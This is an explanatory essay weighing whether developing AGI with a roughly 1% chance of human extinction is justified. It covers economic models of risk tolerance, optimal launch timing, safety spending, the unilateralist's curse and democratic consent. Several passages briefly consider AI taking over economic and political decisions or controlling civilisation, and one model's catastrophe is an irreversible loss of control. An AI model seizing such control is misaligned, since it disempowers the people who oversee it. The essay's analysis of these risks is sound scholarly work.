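Economists have estimated γ from ordinary behaviour, and Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take 1.5 as realistic. With that value, Jones's first model gives about eight years of use and an 8% risk. But in these models the same γ determines how much a rich person values another dollar, how willing people are to gamble, and how they spread spending over their lives. Growiec and Prettner warn that people's saving habits may reveal little about their willingness to risk extinction.

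### Risking everything once

Jones's second model suits the 1% case better because the danger comes all at once. AI either kills everyone on the day the planner adopts it or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The model also accounts for the growth people would have had without AI. Jones then solves for the highest risk worth taking instead of assuming a level of risk.

The calculation for γ = 2 shows why greater wealth justifies so little risk. Jones in effect discounts the future by 2% a year, which makes an endless stream of years worth as much as 50 years now. Living forever at the ceiling of 7 a year would therefore be worth 350. A future without AI is already worth 325, because ordinary growth eventually gets most of the way to the ceiling. Growth of 10% raises the total to about 342, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 4.9%. Even infinite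 consumption starting tomorrow would raise the total only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%.

Jones also considers an AI that halves everyone's yearly chance of dying, from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. His cut-offs are as follows.

| What AI brings if it doesn't kill everyone | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
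| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption, with less discounting | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality, with less discounting | 99% | 91% | 91% |

A 1% risk is below the cut-off in every cell but one. Much smaller increases in growth would also justify it. By the same formulas, a permanent rise from 2% a year to 2.6% would be enough at γ = 2, and a rise to 3.9% would be enough at γ = 3. But if utility is curved enough, no amount of growth justifies a 1% risk. At γ = 5, the cut-off is 0.8% even for infinite consumption.

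Longer lives raise the cut-offs so much because their value has no such ceiling. Each extra year of life is worth about as much as the one before it, while each extra million dollars is worth less. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as being in the same units. In his model, halving mortality turns 50 discounted years of life into 67, which alone would justify a 25% risk. Economic growth adds only a few percentage points at γ = 2 or 3. An AI that only raised life expectancy from 100 years to 102 would justify the 1% gamble. Bostrom's argument about life expectancy works the same way, with much larger gains.

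When Jones counts these extra years, he adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date and keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. If births fell as much as deaths, the population would be no larger at any date, so his planner would gain nothing from the longer lives and the cut-offs would return to 4.9% and 1.9%. Each individual would still be glad to live to 200. *The Paradox of Doom* draws the same distinction in its equations, where new births can offset ordinary deaths in a society's total welfare but do nothing for the person who dies.

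*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* considers the case where AI directly changes the size of the population. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the accepted risk rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. It falls to 36% if utility rises only with the logarithm of the population, and to 8% under a stronger aversion to betting on population size. All these figures are above 1%, but their spread shows how much of the tolerance for risk can come from a view about population ethics that has little to do with economic growth.

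The last two rows of the table need the most care. When Jones discounts the future less, extinction destroys more value, and getting rich sooner matters less because ordinary growth would eventually have made people rich. The cut-off at γ = 3 falls to 0.9%, so a 1% risk is no longer acceptable. With no discounting, the cut-off falls to zero. Adding lower mortality reverses this, because a slightly faster-growing population adds up to an enormous total over a future that the planner hardly discounts. Most of the people who benefit in the 91% result have not been born yet. Jones also gives a less extreme example, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. A planner who doesn't discount would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

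### Why another model gives 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner consider a similar choice by a planner and reach a far stricter answer. They assume that ordinary growth would be 1.75% a year and that AI would raise it to as much as 30%, roughly the rate at which computing hardware has accumulated historically. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest tolerable chance of immediate extinction is 45% at γ = 1, but 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. (One passage in the paper mistakenly adds a percent sign to the probability 0.0028, giving 0.0028% instead of 0.28%.) Across all their growth and discount rates, a 1% chance of extinction is acceptable at γ = 1 but not at γ = 1.5 or 2.

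They again attribute this to the ceiling on utility. Above γ = 1, even extremely fast growth can add only a limited amount of utility, while extinction takes away all of it. But Jones's planner also faces a ceiling and still accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction at γ = 2, so the ceiling can't fully explain the result.

Most of the difference comes from how close people already are to the maximum possible utility. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. People therefore already have 99.5% of the maximum utility at γ = 1.5 and 99.998% at γ = 2, where a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and people have reached only 86% of the maximum.

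If we use Jones's value of six years' consumption for a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's calculation and change nothing else, the cut-off rises from 0.28% to about 16% at γ = 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% at γ = 2. The 1% case is then well below both cut-offs. The value of six at least comes from figures that governments use, whereas it is hard to believe that anyone would exchange tens of thousands of years' consumption for one more year of life. Growiec and Prettner are right that tolerance for risk falls when γ exceeds 1, but it falls almost to nothing mainly because of the consumption level at which they set utility to zero.

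This doesn't show that logarithmic utility is right. Under that assumption, with 30% growth and 3% discounting, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 42 years later. That could mean today's newborns die at 42 so that everyone can be rich until then. Jones finds it unappealing that, if γ is 1 or less, his own planner would take any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

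Growiec and Prettner also expect the fastest growth only if AI takes over the main economic and political decisions, because human decision-makers would slow it down. In their best outcome, a benevolent takeover, people are immensely rich but disempowered. Someone who objects to disempowerment in itself would need to subtract that loss from the benefits before comparing them with any risk of extinction.

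### Who would take the bet

People with different incomes should feel differently about the same gamble. In Jones's models, a poor person gains a lot from extra consumption, while a rich person already has a comfortable life to lose. At γ = 2, his first model gives these prices for a one-time 1% risk of death:

| Yearly consumption now | Permanent rise needed to justify a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.6% |
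| $40,000 | 6.5% |
| $80,000 | 15% |
| $400,000 | 230% |
| $600,000 | No rise is enough |

On these numbers, the founders and investors who stand to make billions from AGI should be the least willing to risk their lives for the money. Those who pursue it anyway may expect a smaller risk, hope for a much longer life, or want something other than consumption. They may also be less cautious than most people, as Growiec and Prettner suspect of the leaders of AI companies.

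Poor people would be rational to accept more risk only if the growth reached them, so it doesn't follow that they want AGI built. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that can't buy a full share in the companies that profit from AI, and finds that such a household may want to veto development even when society as a whole would gain. Taxing AI's owners and giving the money to these households could change that, although some of it would be lost in the transfers. People's willingness to risk their lives for a 2.6% rise also shows how badly they need the money, and a government could provide the same rise through a cash transfer without risking anyone's life.

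Jones's model gives implausible results for the very poor. At γ = 2, utility falls below zero when a person consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which implies that the person would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that, and very few of them would agree. The problem arises because the model assigns death a value of zero and fits the rest of the utility scale to an average American. Logarithmic utility avoids this problem, since it stays positive down to about $100 a year, but it also produces the 33% cut-off. The cut-offs are best read as the risk that well-off people should accept for themselves, and they offer little guidance on a risk to all 8.2 billion people.

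### Rights and growth

Jones's planner has no reason to ask whether it is permissible to endanger people for the sake of consumption. This matters less in his first model, where everyone is identical and shares the gains equally. Population size cancels out, and the planner accepts a risk only when it improves each person's own prospects, so a contractualist who judges risks ex ante could agree. But when incomes differ, the same gamble can be good for a nurse and bad for a surgeon, and the surgeon has a complaint even if the gamble is good on average.

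Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to help can also give extinction extra weight. With 10% growth and γ = 2, the case for accepting a 1% risk fails if killing people is more than about five times as bad as denying them the equivalent benefit. At γ = 3, a factor of two is enough. If AI also halves mortality, the factor must be about forty at γ = 2. A moderate deontologist could therefore refuse to risk extinction for wealth but accept the same risk for longer lives.

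### Paying to lower the risk

The cut-offs compare a risky AI with no AI, but a planner would normally have other choices, such as waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's paper written for effective altruists, adds a pause for safety research and growth from sources other than AI. It finds that including non-AI growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. Non-AI growth also lowers the cut-off in Jones's second model. If consumption would not grow without AI, the cut-off for 10% growth at γ = 2 would be 12% instead of 4.9%.

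The planner could also spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and starts from a one-time 1% risk of extinction within ten years. An American whose life is valued at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

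How much society should spend depends on how much risk the money can remove. Jones assumes that at most half of the risk is removable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67% and expected deaths from 82 million to about 55 million. This result doesn't count future generations. If Jones counts as many future people as are alive now, the best spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

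Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If the starting risk is only 0.1%, for instance, his other baseline assumptions imply spending nothing. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. But the simulations support the weaker claim that spending almost nothing is a mistake unless the risk is very small or very hard to reduce.

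Growiec and Prettner calculate what a complete guarantee of safety would be worth. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and 3% discounting, their planner would give up about a quarter of all consumption, every year forever, to avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction followed by a 1% risk of extinction fifty years later. This is the most the planner would pay for perfect safety, which nobody can provide. Jones's smaller figure is a better guide to how much to spend on safety because it allows for spending that does little to reduce the risk.

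These results mean that a risk such as the 1% case can be below every cut-off in Jones's table and still be unreasonable to take if a few years of heavy spending would remove a third of it.

A developer could also reduce the risk by delaying AI development instead of spending money. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, more capable AI and safety research. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of control, which need not mean extinction. Gan takes its probability at full speed, 75%, from a forecasting group's worked example. In one scenario, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety before starting its original development schedule. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as forecast, a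 delay of seven and a half months keeps the monthly risk under the model's ceiling, and customers lose 4.1%. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately and doesn't say how much loss a given reduction in risk would justify. By the standards of Jones's models, the loss looks very small for the reduction in risk, though this result depends on a productivity of safety research that nobody has measured.

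Real AI companies have weaker reasons than a planner to accept any of these losses. A company that slows down bears the loss itself, while most of the people it makes safer are not its customers or shareholders. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build AGI first. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, so companies' efforts to build AGI are poor evidence that the risk is worth taking. Merging firms, restricting their resources or binding them to commitments can help in some versions of the model, but the growth that makes AGI attractive does not by itself keep the risk below a cut-off.

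## Weighing the risk against other threats to human survival

Even without AGI, nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some technology that nobody has invented yet might end humanity. A friendly superintelligence might prevent all of these. On this argument, people who refuse AGI avoid one large risk of extinction but accept a smaller one that recurs every year.

If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 1% in ten years. Developing AGI at a 1% risk of extinction would then offset that risk in about a decade, provided that success ended every other danger. At a background risk of 0.001% a year, this would take about a thousand years. So the argument depends on an estimate of the background risk and a reason to think that AGI would lower it.

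### How large the other dangers are

The evidence is best for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because humans and other mammals have lived with them for a very long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate based on this history that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year.

Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases have no such record, so people have to guess. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes several guesses in *High risk, low reward*. Some concern "existential catastrophe", which covers extinction and any equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The yearly rates below spread each figure evenly over its period.

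| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate | Time to add up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 2019 | Extinction from natural causes | Below 0.00012% | Over 8,700 years |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from climate change | 0.001% | 1,000 years |
| Nicholas Stern, 2007 | Extinction, as assumed in a review of climate policy | 0.1% | 10 years |
| Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, 2008 | Extinction from any cause, including AI | 0.23% | 4 years 5 months |
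| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause, including AI | 0.23% | 4 years 5 months |

The last two rows overstate the background risk because they include AI, which Ord considers one of the largest dangers. The 0.1% is close to a convention. Stern needed a number for his economic analysis, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose a simulation's settings to match it. The 0.1% figure is reasonable for worked examples, but it is not a measurement.

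These numbers help answer Denkenberger's question on the forum about whether all non-AI risks add up to less than 0.01% over the next century. Ord puts natural risks alone at one in 10,000 per century, or 0.01%. Someone who accepts his figure can answer yes only by assuming that nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics add no risk.

### Aaronson's 2%

The computer scientist Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. If the catastrophe is extinction, that probability amounts to 164 million expected deaths.

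Aaronson's reason was curiosity. He wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, how gravity fits with quantum mechanics, and why there is anything at all. The definition doesn't mention protection from other dangers. Many people share his curiosity, and it gives him a reason to risk his own life, but it's a weak reason to risk the lives of people who don't share it.

In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he discussed other dangers and explained that the 2% was the risk he would tolerate, which readers had mistaken for a forecast. He then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2% as well. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. On balance, he favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

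Aaronson also put the chance of existential catastrophe this century from causes such as nuclear war and ecological collapse at "way higher than 2%", even before AI. His other numbers make this a weaker argument for AGI than it sounds. If the other dangers come to 10%, say, and AI averts a catastrophe 2% of the time, most of the danger remains. The 2% chance of rescue also only cancels the 2% chance that AI causes extinction, so the decision still depends on curiosity. He also wrote that AI had certainly not reduced the overall danger so far, and might have increased it by making the world more volatile. He didn't mean these views as a system, and in *Quips are what I've got* he says that he has no belief system for deciding questions such as whether AI progress should pause.

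### When to stop waiting

Suppose that safety research makes AGI less dangerous every year, while the other dangers continue. Let *b* be the yearly background risk and *p*(*t*) the probability that AGI kills everyone if developers launch it after *t* years. Suppose also that a successful launch ends all the other dangers. Humanity's chance of coming through is the chance of lasting until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

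exp(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting slightly longer lowers the first factor at the rate *b* and raises the second at the rate −*p*′(*t*)/(1 − *p*(*t*)), where −*p*′(*t*) is how fast the AI risk is falling. Waiting pays as long as the second rate is larger. If research removes a constant fraction *r* of the remaining risk each year, the two rates are equal when

*p* = *b*/(*b* + *r*).

Gan credits this condition to Binder and to Bostrom. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, given earlier, has the same form but counts ordinary deaths, whereas Binder's counts only the risk of extinction.

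For example, suppose AI risk starts at 10% and halves every ten years (so *r* is about 0.069), and the background risk is 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is after about 28 years, when AI risk has fallen to 1.4%. The wait adds a 2.8% risk from other causes, so the total chance of extinction is about 4.2%, compared with 10% for an immediate launch. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best delay | AI risk at launch | Total chance of extinction |
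|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 28 years | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| AI risk starts at 50% | 51 years | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| AI risk starts at 1% | None | 1% | 1% |
| AI risk halves every 5 years | 19 years | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| AI risk halves every 50 years | 29 years | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Background risk is 0.01% a year | 61 years | 0.14% | 0.8% |
| Background risk is 1% a year | None | 10% | 10% |

As in Bostrom's model, the starting risk affects how long to wait but not the risk at which to launch. If the risk takes fifty years to halve instead of ten, the best delay hardly changes, but the risk at launch is almost five times as high.

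The last row should worry anyone who expects governments to make this decision. Few people think humanity faces a 1% yearly risk of extinction, but a government that fears invasion or nuclear attack may well put the risk to itself that high. If it cares only about its own survival, it will launch at once, and the expected death toll will be 820 million.

Under the rule, the best choice in the 1% case is to launch immediately, because 1% is already below 1.4%. The choice is close, because a year's delay is worthwhile if that year's research would lower the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points, and halving the risk every ten years lowers it by 0.07 points in the first year. Progress could be much faster. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the risk every 2.9 months. At that speed, the best delay is about fourteen months,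 and the total chance of extinction falls from 1% to roughly 0.15%. Whether to delay therefore depends on the speed of safety research, and a guess at that speed could easily be wrong by a factor of forty.

Counting the ordinary deaths that occur while AGI is delayed greatly raises the acceptable risk. If AI risk halves every ten years, the simplest version of Bostrom's model favors launching once the risk is down to about 26%. If all other threats to human survival together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year, they account for 8.2 million expected deaths a year, about an eighth of the number of people who die anyway. These threats become a major consideration mainly for people who care whether humanity has a future.

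### Going through the danger faster

One way to reduce the total risk of a dangerous period is to shorten it. Suppose the present stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and would normally last a century. The total risk is then about 9.5%. If everything developed twice as fast, the stage would last fifty years and the total risk would be about 4.9%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner build their argument on this idea. They argue that slowing down keeps humanity at a dangerous stage for longer, and that stopping keeps it there forever, which makes a catastrophe eventually certain. They imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

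Their second argument is that richer societies will pay more for safety because extra consumption is worth less to them. Jones's richer people were more cautious for the same reason. The yearly risk may therefore rise while a society is getting rich and fall once it is rich enough to spend more on safety, and faster growth makes that turning point come sooner. In this model, long-term survival is possible only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. The diminishing value of consumption weakened the case for risking extinction to consume more, but here it gives people more reason to value growth for the safety it can buy.

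Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation in which the yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years, and then declines. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving all the human-made dangers. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, while a one-time 1% risk would lower it by 0.65 points. To make up for a 1% risk, AGI would therefore have to bring all of technology and safety policy forward by a little over nine years.

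Faster growth makes people safer only under certain conditions:

- The yearly risk must eventually fall towards zero. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at almost any speed.
- Protective technology has to speed up along with the dangerous kind. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve with time at a fixed pace, and speeding up everything else reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.
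- Governments have to spend sensibly on safety as people get richer. Carl Shulman, whom a commenter quotes in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that an early version of the model treats safety policy as if all of humanity chose it together to maximise welfare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a bad enough failure of policy could reverse their result.
- The danger must come mainly from living with a technology, as it does with nuclear arsenals, rather than from developing it.

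The 1% case fails the last condition, because the whole risk comes at launch. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when it arrives, developing all of them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and never developing the dangerous ones is safest. In practice, people face both kinds of danger. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out in its abstract that stagnation is not perfectly safe once any risky technology exists, and concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. This is a good argument against halting all technological progress, but it doesn't show that AGI should be part of that progress now.

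### What survival is worth in a dangerous world

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is only four centuries if *r* is 20% but nearly a thousand if *r* is 0.1%.

If the risk of human extinction is the same every century, halving it in this century alone is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. This may surprise people who think the world is very dangerous, since a higher risk leaves more to remove. But a higher risk also means that a later disaster is likely to destroy humanity sooner. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth a hundred times less if the risk is 20% per century than if it is 0.2%.

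Applied to AGI, the model gives results that depend mostly on how long the protection lasts:

| Other dangers, per century | AGI halves them for one century | AGI halves them forever |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worth a risk of up to 11% | Worth a risk of up to 56% |
| 0.2% | Worth a risk of up to 0.1% | Worth a risk of up to 50% |

Under these assumptions, the 1% gamble makes sense in a dangerous world even if AGI helps for only a hundred years, but in a safe world it makes sense only if the help lasts. Supporters of AGI who appeal to humanity's enormous future must assume that the help lasts in either case, because humanity is unlikely to have an enormous future if it faces a 20% risk every century.

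Many of them believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, they should do everything they can to survive it. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have. He finds little reason to expect the danger to end soon. The usual argument for a high risk today is that people have invented powerful technologies. But they will presumably invent more powerful ones.

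He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every threat. This possibility is the one that matters to people who want AGI as protection, but such control also sounds a lot like disempowerment.

### Whether AGI would protect anyone

Binder's rule assumes that a successful launch removes the whole background risk. If AGI removes only part of it, *b* should stand for the yearly reduction that AGI achieves. For example, if AGI would cut the background risk from 0.1% a year to 0.05%, and AI risk halves every ten years, the best time to launch becomes when AI risk has fallen to 0.7%. In the 1% case, it is then worth waiting almost five years. If AGI would raise the other risks, people who want humanity to survive have no reason to launch it at any level of AI risk.

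AGI could quite possibly increase other threats to human survival. An AI that can design vaccines may also be able to design pathogens, and people other than its owners might use it. Thorstad gives a similar example from asteroid defence. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord thinks that developing the system would be more dangerous than the asteroids. Supporters of AGI sometimes list malicious AI among the threats it would guard against. A world that never built AGI would face much less of that threat, so crediting AGI with stopping it would be double counting.

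Tools more specialised than AGI could reduce some of the same dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention vaccines, quarantines and monitoring sewage for new diseases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends "differential technological development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of this could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. In the timing rule, halving the background risk with such tools lengthens the best delay as much as halving the protection AGI offers would, and it also makes people safer while they wait.

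Specialised tools, though, work only against threats that somebody has already thought of, while a superintelligence might recognise and stop a new one. This is the best reason to want a general system, but using one this way requires trusting it with a great deal of power.

### Building AGI later, or never

If there is any constant background risk of extinction, however small, Binder's rule implies that AGI should be launched eventually, because a constant risk is sure to kill everyone in the end. The rule therefore supports a delay but never a permanent ban. Critics of a pause reply that a delay may turn into a ban.

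Aaronson describes a similar case from history. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists who feared meltdowns and nuclear proliferation helped make nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel. They were trying to prevent a catastrophe and, in his view, contributed to another one. Restrictions on peaceful nuclear explosions have lasted even longer. Engineers once hoped to use such explosions to redirect rivers and deflect asteroids, but they never have.

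If only one country pauses AI development, competition makes the pause less likely to become permanent. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. A government that expected to lose its lead would probably end the pause too soon. A worldwide agreement would remove that pressure, so a pause under one is more likely to become permanent. The agreement could set an end date, but the safety research might not be finished by then. It could instead require developers to pass a safety test before restarting, but the test might be impossible to pass.

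The chance that a pause becomes permanent matters more if a permanent ban is likely to lead to extinction. In the example that starts with a 10% risk of extinction, waiting 28 years raises the chance of survival from 90% to about 96%. If a permanent ban meant certain extinction, a 6% chance that the pause became permanent would cancel that gain. But people could still develop vaccines, better early warning and safer energy under a ban on AGI. If a permanent ban had only a 20% chance of leading to extinction, the pause would be worthwhile even if it had about a 37% chance of becoming permanent.

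A pause improves the odds of survival only if somebody uses the time to make AGI safer or to reduce the other dangers. Gan considers a pause in which a laboratory stops improving its models and uses all its computing power to serve customers. Such a laboratory does no safety research, so its next model would be about as dangerous after the pause as before it, while the risk from its existing models would continue. Slowing development without doing more safety research similarly spreads the same dangerous steps over more months.

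Someone who thought AGI's risk would never fall below 1% could still want to refuse it forever for the sake of human survival. But to prefer a thousand years without AGI to a one-time 1% risk that ended every other danger, they would have to believe that those other dangers pose a combined risk below about 0.001% a year. Ord estimates that much risk from climate change alone, so nuclear war and engineered pandemics would have to add almost nothing, or people would have to find another way to prevent them.

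## Deciding who may accept the risk

Suppose one company consults nobody and launches an AGI with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, while a second launches one with a 5% chance after winning a worldwide referendum. The expected deaths are 8.2 million for the first launch and 410 million for the second. Someone who objects only to the size of the risk should prefer the first company, while someone who objects only to having no say in it should prefer the second.

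Many opponents of AGI object both that the risk is too high and that nobody has the authority to take it. These objections need different remedies. Safety research can lower the risk without giving anyone the authority to take it. That authority could come from a vote, which would not make the risk any smaller. The objection about authority would remain even if every calculation came out in favour of AGI. If people have a right not to be endangered, they can also waive it, so it matters who has agreed to the risk.

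### One optimist is enough

The unilateralist's curse is a practical reason not to leave the decision to whoever can build AGI. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who could each carry out a project that affects everybody. All of these people want what is best for everybody, but any of them may misjudge the project. If each acts on their own judgement, the project goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic of them approves. The more people who could do it, the more likely it is that at least one is too optimistic.

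If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 67%. With ten developers, it is 89%. This is true even if none of them is greedy or careless.

Australia's rabbits show how this can happen. In the mid-1800s, many people could have brought wild rabbits into the country. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting that a few would do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

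The curse also works in reverse when one person can block a project that everyone else supports. The table compares the results of different rules if each of the five developers has a 20% chance of misjudging a project, whether it is harmful or good.

| Rule | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may proceed | 67% | 0.03% |
| One developer decides for all | 20% | 20% |
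| Three of the five must agree | 6% | 6% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

A simple majority makes the fewest mistakes overall, but if the danger is extinction, wrongly launching AGI is worse than wrongly blocking it. Developers who wrongly block AGI can change their minds next year, though some patients it might have saved will have died in the meantime, but they cannot reverse a launch that killed everyone. This is a reason to require more than a simple majority.

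The calculation also assumes that developers make their mistakes independently, but AI companies read the same papers, hire one another's staff and run similar tests. If they were always right or wrong together, a harmful project would have a 20% chance of going ahead under every rule in the table. The 67% is therefore too high for companies that think alike, but voting also protects people less, because it can't correct a mistake they all share. Commercial motives, which the model leaves out, make a launch more likely.

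Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Developers can share their evidence. They can also consider why others have chosen not to proceed. If four equally capable rivals have looked at the same project and held back, the fifth has probably overestimated its value. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever the project looks better than doing nothing. When four people could each act, each should go ahead only if the project looks better by at least the size of a typical error in estimating its value.

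A developer can also keep its own opinion but let the group decide. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They waited until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 reached broad agreement on safety guidelines.

Asilomar was an agreement among the people able to do the experiments, and for AGI that may be the wrong group to decide. Two developers out of three might approve a project that almost everyone else opposes. A vote among developers would also exclude people who never learned to build AGI because they thought it too dangerous, which biases the result in favour of building. A developer that plans to go ahead whatever the result also has a weak claim to a vote.

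Some people think the unilateralist's curse does more good than harm. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the inventors of the idea admit that history does not clearly support them. Much progress came from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

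This record is a good reason to tolerate mavericks when other people can recover from their mistakes. It provides little evidence about the 1% case, because humanity survived every mistake in it. Past mavericks may also have been lucky. Bostrom and colleagues note that centuries of bold science may amount to one large gamble on innovation that happened to succeed, in which case the many successes are not independent evidence for boldness.

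Their earlier version contains a more worrying objection, that helping a group act together is bad if the group is already too powerful. Society is better off, for example, when the bosses of a criminal cartel fall out. AI companies that learned to agree on when to launch might also learn to agree on prices or on how to keep out competitors. Outsiders would therefore need to supervise any agreement about launches, and the people whose lives are at stake have the best claim to choose those supervisors.

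### Asking 8.2 billion people

In medicine, each patient gives or refuses informed consent to their own treatment. Häggström considers extending this to AI and faces a dilemma from Sven Ove Hansson's work on fair systems of risk-taking. If everyone exposed to a project can veto it, hardly any large project will go ahead. Without a veto, some people will bear a risk they never accepted, and Hansson thinks calling that informed consent is misleading because they cannot opt out.

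For AGI, the first option, requiring everyone's consent, amounts to a ban. Even if each of 8.2 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03%. One person who refused by mistake, out of spite or as a joke could deny everyone else a cure for ageing.

Häggström accepts that the medical standard doesn't suit engineering projects that affect whole societies, but he doesn't think companies may therefore proceed without asking. Even if AGI killed nobody, it would disrupt work and transform the rest of society, so he thinks people are entitled to a democratic decision. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his more recent criticism of Bostrom, he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

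A solid majority is harder to reach if the total includes the roughly 2.4 billion people under eighteen. If it means 60% of everyone alive, 4.9 billion people must agree, which is about 85% of all adults. Sixty percent of adults is 3.5 billion people, or only 42% of humanity.

The wording of the question matters just as much. A ballot that offered only AGI now or never would leave out the option of waiting until it is safer, which many of the earlier calculations support. People who preferred to wait ten years would have to guess which answer came closer to their view. For consent to be real, the public would need a say in which options were on the ballot, well before a company had a finished system and billions of dollars that depended on a yes vote.

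Voters would also need to know how much risk they were accepting. Researchers' estimates run from below 0.01% to 70%, so putting "1%" on the ballot would mean assuming an answer to the main question they disagree about. The companies that want permission to develop AGI also own much of the relevant evidence, so voters would have to rely partly on them to judge the risk.

### Could a majority vote license a 33% risk?

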